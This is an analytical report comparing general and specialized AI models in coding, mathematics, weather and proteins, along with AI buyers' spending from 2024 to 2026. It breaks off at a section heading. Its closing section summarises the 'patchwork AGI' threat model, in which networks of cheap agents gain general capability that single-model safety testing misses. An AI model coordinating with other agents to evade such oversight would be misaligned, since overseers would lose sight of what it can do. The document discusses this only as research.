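Cursor's Composer models scored higher with each round of additional training. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first version, and Composer 2 added continued pretraining. The cleanest comparison is between Composer 2 and 2.5, which share a base model. Composer 2.5 used roughly twice as much computation on top of that base, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual was 79.8 percent, up from 73.7. But the tasks and training methods also changed, so the extra computation can't explain the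 whole gain.

How large a specialized coding model needs to be depends on the task. Composer has to understand vague requests and work through large programs for hours, which takes many of a generalist's abilities. A model that only completes the current line could be much smaller.

Cursor's reason for training a broader model once it had more computation is less clear. The company may have found that other subjects help with code, or that developers also want help with data and documents. SpaceX also had a commercial reason, since Grok was already a general product and Musk was pitching the new model to Wall Street as well as programmers (The Next Web's *Musk’s SpaceXAI ships ‘Opus-class’ Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic*). Finding out whether the breadth made Grok better at programming would require comparing it with a coding-only model trained with the same computation.

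Breadth at least didn't prevent Grok 4.6's successor from improving at code. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a score of 46.3 percent on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4 for Grok 4.6, along with gains in law, medicine and electrical engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on CursorBench, at 51.8 percent.

Cursor kept its cheaper specialist, Composer 2.5, alongside these models, and its product page still offered it for everyday programming after the renaming. Grok 4.5 launched at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, four times and 2.4 times Composer 2.5's standard prices. Cursor promised more models of Composer's size but didn't promise they would be coding specialists.

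### OpenAI's Codex models

The general laboratories have mostly put their coding ability into their main models. Anthropic's Claude Code runs the same Claude models that other customers use. OpenAI also had separate coding models, called Codex, for a time, but they soon had little advantage over its general ones. In Cursor's harness, the general GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3 Codex on all three tests, by 1.7 to 4.8 points. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.3 Codex still led on Terminal-Bench, with 77.3 percent against 75.1. GPT-5.5, a general model, then scored 82.7 percent, and Artificial Analysis tested that model in the Codex tool in May.

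OpenAI seems to have merged its coding line into its general one, although benchmark scores can't establish what it decided or why. Cost is a plausible reason. If the next general model will match the coding model anyway, OpenAI would have to train, test and serve a separate model for a lead of a few months. It can also spread the cost of a general model over customers who never write code. Cursor had few such customers before SpaceX bought it, so it had less to gain from paying for skills other than coding.

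## Mathematics: from purpose-built provers to general models

General models have overtaken specialists most clearly in mathematics. In July 2024 two purpose-built Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems for them. A year later, general reasoning models reached gold-medal scores working from the same text as the students. In 2026 general models solved hundreds of open research problems, and in November one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

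### How the 2024 systems worked

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's proof checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. For example, to prove that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, a user can split the claim into cases, *n* even and *n* odd. Lean then lists the two smaller claims that still need proofs, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

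This makes proving a theorem something like a game, in which the claims left to prove are the position and the proof steps are the moves. If every position offers 20 plausible steps and a proof takes 15 steps, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ sequences to try. If a network can narrow each choice to two steps, there are only 32,768. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that had mastered chess and Go. AlphaProof trained on each proof it found that Lean accepted, which made it better at harder problems.

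People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. To get enough training problems, the AlphaProof team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about 1 million written problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. A faulty translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof also trained on disproving false statements. During the contest, it generated variations of each problem and trained on those until it could solve the original.

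AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine derived every fact it could from the diagram. If those facts didn't complete a proof, the language model suggested an extra point or line and the engine tried again. On the 2024 geometry problem, the model added a point that created a right angle and several pairs of similar triangles. The system found a proof within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem.

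AlphaGeometry2's formal language also limited which problems it could solve. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the language could express 88 percent of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the system solved 84 percent of the full set. So about three quarters of the problems it failed to solve were ones the language couldn't express.

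AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants managed, but it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Students work in two sessions of 4.5 hours, while the systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for others.

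### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six olympiad problems and scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

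OpenAI reached a gold-medal score the same month with what Scientific American describes as a general-purpose reasoning model. Google had prepared Gemini with extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. By contrast, OpenAI's model got "very little IMO-specific work", according to the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* recounts that a core team of three spent two months on the final effort, using methods meant to improve reasoning in other fields too.

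Developers train general models on a lot of mathematics during reinforcement learning, but unlike AlphaProof, these models can also write a program or summarize a contract.

Aristotle, a purpose-built prover from the company Harmonic, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), so the medals alone don't show that general models had moved ahead. The provers Seed-Prover 1.5 and AxiomProver solved 11 and 12, respectively, of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gave the general model Claude Opus 4.5 a set of Lean tools, also solved all 12. Scores were now so close to the maximum that contests could no longer show which approach was better.

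### Open problems in 2026

Research problems gave better evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements came from square grids, and their number of such pairs grew only slightly faster than *n*. Most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This δ is small, but with enough points the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any chosen factor.

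OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

In August an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced ten more results, on subjects from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor, but the result suggests that the ability wasn't unique to one company's model.

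On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one unreleased model. Most results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, as Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that computation at very roughly $100 to $1,000, and reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

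The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on about one in eleven. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. That is still cheap for a research result, but a company that wanted one particular problem solved could easily have paid without getting a solution.

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step, Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

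### How much people helped

The amount of human guidance varied a lot. For most of the October results, people chose the problem and wrote one prompt. OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the others contained. One of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed much more computation.

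Levent Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked with Claude on the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until Claude got well ahead of him near the end. The proof is strong evidence of what a general model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

In September, OpenAI heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it put agents, all running one internal model, to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, the agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both companies'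 models, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had sent its first prompt after information about their work reached the company. Even a rumor helps a team decide which problem is worth an expensive attempt.

### Why breadth helped

The unit-distance proof shows how knowledge of one field can help in another. Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid using Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more unit distances. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised to find them useful in plane geometry.

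AlphaGeometry 2 could not have expressed this argument in its language. AlphaProof could have stated it in Lean, but would have had to find it by searching over formal steps. A model that reasons in ordinary language can sketch a plan, switch to a different method and leave the details until later. AlphaProof learned through search and practice, the general methods that Sutton's essay recommends, but it could apply them only to statements in Lean.

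Programming skill helps too, because Lean is a programming language. In 2024 people had to translate even the olympiad's short problem statements into Lean by hand. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI also sells to ChatGPT subscribers, formalized and verified the whole Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

Nobody has measured how much these skills contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train two models with the same amount of computation, one on everything and one mainly on mathematics. The general models of 2026 were also newer than AlphaProof and probably used far more computation, so a modern specialist with as much computation might do just as well.

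A purpose-built prover would be harder to pay for, because only people who need proofs would use it. OpenAI builds its main models for customers who write code and documents, and trying one on mathematics costs only the extra runs. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28. By September 21, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics.

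### The proof checker stays

The general models still rely on one very narrow program, Lean's proof checker, which applies the same fixed rules to every proof, however long, but can't suggest how to prove anything. AlphaProof used it throughout its search for proofs. In OpenAI's August and September work, the model found the argument first and then translated it into Lean.

The checker also lets mathematicians trust a proof too long for anyone to read. Alpöge's proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A mathematician who trusts the checker needs to read only the formal statement and its definitions. For the October result about zeros above 7/8, the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

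The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the October results, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Some purpose-built systems are used for this translation. Aristotle and AxiomProver have both translated solutions to open Erdős problems into Lean, and the French company Mistral offers Leanstral, an open-source agent for formalizing research.

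### Weather and proteins

Mathematics suits language models partly because mathematicians already write their work as text. Weather data are mostly numbers. GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points around the globe. At one token per number, a single snapshot would take about 235 million tokens, far more than a language model can usually read at once. GraphCast processes the whole grid at once and predicts the weather six hours later, with only about 37 million parameters, a seventh as many as FunctionGemma.

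In 2025 weather services and AI companies were still choosing purpose-built models for forecasting. In February the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. Google had one of the best general models, Gemini, but used its specialized WeatherNext models to produce the forecasts Gemini gave.

Microsoft's Aurora, also from 2025, shows that a weather model can be fairly broad. Its developers pretrained one model on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and detailed weather. These tasks involve the same physical world and similar grids of data, so general training on one kind of data can help with all of them. Aurora is still specialized compared with Claude or Gemini, because it can't read text such as a storm report.

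Purpose-built models also remained the standard choice for protein structure in 2025. AlphaFold 3 predicts the position of each atom in a protein and in the molecules attached to it. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released that June, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. These models learn from measured structures and comparisons of related protein sequences, and scientific articles describe only a small part of that information in words.

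The form of the data probably matters more to the difference between these fields and mathematics than a computer's ability to check proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and results in these fields can be tested too. Forecasters can check a prediction within days, and biologists can compare a predicted structure with a measured one. But these examples show what developers and forecasters chose in 2025, and none includes a direct test against a general model from late 2026. Such a model might also do well indirectly, by writing and training its own specialized forecasting model.

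## What buyers use and pay for, 2024 to 2026

Many companies tried to cut their AI bills in 2026. Surveys and news reports mostly describe switches to cheaper general models, often with open weights, and few switches to specialized models. On OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to hundreds of models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in early December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending there.

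A company can save money with a smaller model, a cheaper general model of any size, an open-weight model or a specialized model, and a single change can combine several of these. News reports often treat these savings as one trend.

### What OpenRouter's customers used in 2025

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, focusing on November 2024 to November 2025. It concluded that no single model would dominate. The team came from the venture capital firm a16z and from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models and so would benefit from that outcome.

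Closed models processed about 70 percent of tokens on average, and open-weight models reached about a third by the end of the period. More than half of the open-weight tokens were used for roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, and only 15 to 20 percent for programming. The growth in open-weight use in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what businesses were buying.

Among the open-weight models in the study, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. This seems to weaken Nvidia's argument that small models should do most of the work in agents, but OpenRouter can't count use on people's own machines, where small models are the most common. Aubakirova and colleagues say that total use of small models may have grown.

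The study has no category for specialized models, but some appear by name. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a programming model, created the market for models of 15 to 70 billion parameters almost by itself in late 2024. A year later xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, another programming model, processed more tokens than any other reasoning model, even excluding its free launch period. By then, programming had grown from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half. Finance, health and legal work were among the lower-volume categories, so a model specialized in one of those fields would have had far fewer tokens to spread its cost over.

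### Open weights take most of the tokens

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the following twelve months, in which customers used 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as the year before. Agents account for much of the increase. Software keys that OpenRouter classifies as agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

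If open-weight models process three quarters of the tokens for a quarter of the money, closed models earn about nine times as much per token. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first in the week to December 7, with 77.8 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 in fourth place. But *Chinese Models Lead Usage for the 30th Week* (Liu, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that coding makes up 16.2 percent of all spending on the platform, and that Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that money and the DeepSeek model 5.2 percent.

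All ten of the most-used models in early December appear to be generalists. Five have "Flash" in their names, which developers use for faster, cheaper versions, and a sixth, GPT-6 Luna, is OpenAI's cheap model. Another, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and is free to use. The ranking suggests that cheaper generalists gained the most from the year's growth, and that they were often too large to run on a phone or laptop.

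Vercel, which hosts websites and sells access to models through a similar service, saw the same shift. Open-weight models processed 56 percent of its tokens in August, their first majority (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

These shares cover only part of the market because, as Liu points out, OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. The figures leave out large companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and everyone who uses ChatGPT in a browser, so they probably understate closed models. They also leave out companies that run their own fine-tuned models, so they understate specialists too. And OpenRouter attracts customers who want to change models, because it makes changing easy.

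### The bills of spring 2026

By the end of April, Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools. It then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, according to Lin (2026), in *Microsoft's Nadella Warns That AI May Reshape Global Value Chains*. Microsoft also spent its entire annual AI budget and planned to cancel some internal licenses for Claude Code from June 30. The tool cost between $500 and $2,000 per engineer per month. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its salaries.

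Many companies had told employees to use AI as much as possible, and some ranked them internally by how much they used, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Agents then multiplied the number of tokens one person could use. The Swiss bank UBS found a company where one user had spent $35,000 in a month.

The overruns happened despite falling token prices because a bill also depends on how many tokens a customer uses. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84 percent between January and November, but customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens, so they spent 8.4 times as much. In November, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported that bills were still rising while token prices fell.

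### What companies did about the cost

About 60 percent of companies are controlling what they spend on AI, according to a frequently repeated UBS figure. The figure comes from early survey results in a June 23 report by the analyst Karl Keirstead's team, which Zhao Ying describes in *UBS Finds 60% Already Control AI Spending* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It counts companies that limited spending in some way, mainly through guardrails on token use. Caixin's *UBS: 60% of Companies Are Controlling AI Spending With Guardrails* (2026) describes it the same way. The figure doesn't show that 60 percent of companies switched to low-cost or Chinese models, though a reader could easily conclude this because the headline of Zhao's article also mentions those models.

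The table sorts the reported cases by what each company moved to. Two cases come from the Wall Street Journal's July report, as Jinduan retells it, and most of the others come from UBS.

| Who | What changed | Moved to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large global bank | Runs Qwen on its own machines alongside Claude | Open-weight generalist | Zhao |
| Customers of Hex, a data analysis company | About half connected Kimi within two weeks | Open-weight generalist | Jinduan |
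| Companies with usage quotas | Give employees a lower-tier model once they reach a limit | Cheaper generalist | Zhao |
| Some large companies outside technology | Send low-value requests to small models | Smaller model | Zhao |
| Zoom | Began fine-tuning Meta's Llama in about 2023 and also uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Specialist with open weights | Jinduan |
| Uber | Limited spending per employee | No change of model | Lin |
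| A company in UBS's research | Cut its internal AI tools from five to two | No change of model reported | Zhao |

Zoom is the only specialist case in the table. Like Harvey and Cursor, it sells AI features to many customers, so it can spread the cost of training over their requests. Bridgewater is an exception because it trained a model for its own use. The Hex example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a customer that connects Kimi may still send most of its work to another model.

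Keirstead's team returned to the subject in August, surveying mostly large companies outside technology. Zhao's *UBS Enterprise Survey* reports that these companies had started to pay attention to what AI cost but had not cut their total spending. They still usually chose GPT and Claude. Government suppliers and traditional companies worried more about security and control, while technology companies were more willing to use Chinese open-weight models. That fits the subjects of two reports from the summer, Ruwitch's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), though the second suggests that the interest had spread beyond startups.

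Other surveys found more alarm about token costs, but they came from companies with something to sell. Cloudera, whose software lets companies manage data and run AI on their own systems, found that 89 percent of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans over token costs (Kelly (2026), *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*). "Redesigned" could cover anything from a shorter prompt to a new model. In July the consulting firm EY found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs, and that many were developing custom software in-house, which need not involve a custom model (McWilliams (2026), *EY Survey*). The companies UBS spoke to also preferred to build their main AI systems themselves, and most built on GPT or Claude.

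### The September price cuts

The developers of general models responded by cutting prices. On September 22 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it said cost its top business customers half as much as the previous versions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Madison Mills (2026), in Axios' *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, adds that Grok 4.7 had come out a day earlier with low cost as its main attraction. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash earlier that month and said it beat the company's previous flagship on several benchmarks. Use of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose 172 percent in a week.

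All of these are general models, so the cuts also raised the number of calls that a specialist needed to break even.

Use grew quickly after the cuts. In every full week from September 28, OpenRouter's customers used more tokens than in the entire year to November 2025. Most of the growth was in the cheapest models. In the month to November 22, use of the updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 grew more than sevenfold, while use of GPT-6 Luna grew by 52 percent.

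Elasticity is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is above 1, buyers spend more in total as prices fall, which Mills and others call the Jevons paradox. In September she cited research from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that this was happening. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter measured an elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter but only 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to November 16. In the latest four-week comparison, paid token use rose 39 percent and spending hardly changed, so the average price must have fallen by about 28 percent.

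Both measures probably exaggerate the effect of price, because agents also improved during the year and people would have used them more even at unchanged prices. The 2025 study probably understates the effect. It found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, an elasticity of less than 0.1, but it compared different models at one time, and the expensive ones were usually better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 38 times as much per token as the small model Qwen 2 7B, and customers used it about 9,000 times as much. This shows that buyers care about quality, but not what they would do if Claude's price fell.

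### How fast the price of a given ability falls

OpenRouter's 84 percent fall is in the average price customers paid, so it also reflects changes in which models they used and how. Agents, for example, reread a lot of cached text, which costs less. An uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. Suppose the three prices are $0.05 for cached input, $0.40 for uncached input and $1.40 for output, per million tokens. A customer whose tokens are 50 percent cached input, 45 percent uncached input and 5 percent output pays an average of $0.275 per million. If those shares change to 90, 9 and 1 percent, the average falls by 65 percent to $0.095, although no price has changed.

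Something like this seems to have happened. Between early January and early November, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.12 for agents, but only from $0.82 to $0.41 for people.

A better measure is the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked this price for models that matched GPT-3.5's score of 64.8 percent on the MMLU exam questions. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about nineteenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI looked at several benchmarks in 2025 and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

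These series have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and they compare prices per token, although newer models may generate more tokens per answer. The cheapest model in Stanford's series was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small general model. So at that modest level of ability, buyers got very large savings from small models without needing specialized ones.

A price that falls nineteenfold a year halves about every three months, or twice during a specialized model's six-month payback period. Prices may fall more slowly for tasks that need abilities only the newest models have.

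### Why buyers still pay for the best models

In June, a million output tokens cost $5 on Claude Haiku 4.5, $25 on recent versions of Opus and $50 on Fable 5. A buyer has reason to pay the highest price when the best model succeeds at work that cheaper ones usually fail at.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 percent.

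A hypothetical example shows how much doubling the success rate can save. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and a client tries an AI first, hiring the freelancer only if it fails. An attempt costs $40 with the best model and $20 with a cheaper one, plus $50 to check the result. If the best model succeeds 41 percent of the time and the cheaper one 21 percent, the expected cost is $444 with the best model and $544 with the cheaper one. The client therefore saves an average of $100 by paying $20 more for the model. If both models succeeded almost every time, as with sorting routine requests, the client would have no reason to pay the extra $20.

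Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects, and the scores come from the company that sells it. But the example helps explain how closed models can still receive most of the spending while handling only about a quarter of the tokens. OpenRouter's data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they cover what customers paid, not whether the work succeeded.

Habit and the work of switching systems may also play a part. About 40 percent of the customers who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a far higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early customers had found the first model that could do their job and had built their systems around it. Other customers switched easily. Marty Kausas, head of the customer support company Pylon, said he saw "zero" customer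 loyalty. AI companies were offering Pylon free credits to win its business, and one had given it about $1.6 million worth.

### Why scale favors a few suppliers

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before it has a single user, and each further user then costs relatively little. If training costs *F*, serving a million tokens costs *c*, and the developer sells *Q* million tokens over the model's life, the average cost per million is

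*F*/*Q* + *c*.

Suppose *F* is $1 billion and *c* is $1. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, and a rival with the same model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11. The larger developer can charge $3 per million and make a profit, while the rival would lose money at that price. The larger developer can then spend its profit on a better model.

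Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyze this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe economies of scope as well as scale, since a developer can sell one general model for many purposes. They found fierce competition among the leading developers at the time, but warn that the market could tip toward a few suppliers and that companies might extend their power by combining several stages of the business. SpaceX later combined stages in this way when it added Cursor to its computers and models.

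Only economies of scope directly favor general models. Economies of scale favor whoever sells the most tokens, whether the model is general or specialized, but they can put specialized models at a serious disadvantage. For example, a company that spends $1 million on a specialized model and uses it for 100 billion tokens adds $10 to the cost of every million tokens.

### Open weights, distillation and competition

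Only the original developer of an open-weight model pays *F*. Any company with suitable machines can serve the model, and if several do, competition pushes the price toward *c*. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year.

Distillation lowers the cost of making a competing model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, its first general model, from scratch, but used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company didn't claim to have the strongest model and was betting that businesses would prefer one they could customize. If that bet succeeds, more specialized models will be built on a general model that Thinking Machines has already paid for.

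Open weights haven't spread use evenly across models, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 31 percent. In late 2025, no open-weight model had consistently held more than about a quarter of even the tokens that went to open-weight models. But a supplier of open weights has little power to raise its price, because customers can get the same model from another host. That is good for buyers, but it's unclear who will pay for the next model. Liu notes that Chinese developers have won most of the use but have yet to show they can make money from it.

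The lead in spending isn't secure either. On November 30, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). One day on one platform is weak evidence, but it is consistent with competition among several suppliers. These suppliers compete mainly by offering general models, so having many suppliers doesn't necessarily mean having many specialized models.

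### Nadella's warning

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in a June 2026 essay that neither society nor politics would accept a future in which a few models captured all the economic value. He compared the danger to the early years of globalization, when outsourcing emptied out industrial regions even while national output looked healthy (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). He fears that AI could do the same to whole industries by turning their expert knowledge into a cheap commodity that a few companies sell. In an interview the same month, he predicted that the next phase of the industry would rely more on cheaper models (Hess, 2026, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella warns against AI profits being absorbed*).

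Microsoft would benefit from that outcome. Its cloud service offers models from many developers, including DeepSeek, and the company sells its own mid-sized models as a cheaper option.

As a remedy, Nadella proposes that each company put three things of its own between its staff and the models: private tests based on its real work, reinforcement learning on its own data, and a system that retrieves its documents. Bridgewater did the first two when it trained its document filter. The tests may be the most useful part for a company that never trains a model. It could use them to tell when a cheaper general model has become good enough, and they would make it easier to leave a supplier that charges too much.

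## What each outcome would mean for the first AGI

Companies that tried to spend less on AI in 2026 mostly moved to cheaper general models, rarely to specialized ones. A group at Google DeepMind expects such choices to affect how AGI arrives. If frontier models cost too much for most work, general capability might first appear in a network of cheaper agents, none of which has it alone. Safety testing could miss it because developers mostly test one model at a time.

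### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call such a network a "patchwork AGI". Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough.
2. This demand leads developers to build many cheap agents, each suited to particular work.
3. The agents end up with different skills, partly because software that improves an agent in one field can make it worse in others.
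4. Shared communication protocols let agents find each other and pass on work, or sell it.
5. An agent with a large task can split it up and send each part to whichever agent does it best.
6. With enough skills and good enough coordination, the network can do any task people routinely do, although no agent in it can.

In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

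The change could be gradual or sudden. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and the network picks a suitable agent for each one 80 percent of the time. It gets all ten right in 11 percent of attempts. If new coordinating software raises that rate to 98 percent, the network gets all ten right in 82 percent of attempts with the same agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognize such a network as an AGI.

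They add that people could be part of the network, supplying things agents lack, such as legal standing, trust or a body. That makes it harder to tell when a patchwork AGI has arrived, because an economy of people and agents can already do everything people do. The definition therefore needs some limit on how much people contribute.

The economic part of the argument is half right so far. Buyers did choose cheaper models, but those models were mostly generalists. Two cheap generalists have similar skills, so they gain less from passing work to each other than two specialists would.

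Tomašev and colleagues suggest that custom models may still be slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a lot. But a slightly lower price is a weak reason to build a custom model, because its owner would have to use it an enormous amount to recover the cost of building it.

### Limits that agents have outgrown

The hypothesis also assumes that single agents are still quite limited. Tomašev and colleagues write that agents can't complete long tasks, and that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software work, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

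This is out of date. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified the whole Navier–Stokes proof, which would have taken a person far longer than three hours. Producing the financial report no longer takes four agents, because a single legal or coding agent can now search, read long documents and run code in one job.

The description of AI skills as patchy still fits, since even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of a human professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But it did far better than the best agent of a year earlier. As single models improve, a network has fewer gaps to fill and less time to fill them before a single model does.

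### Drexler's services model

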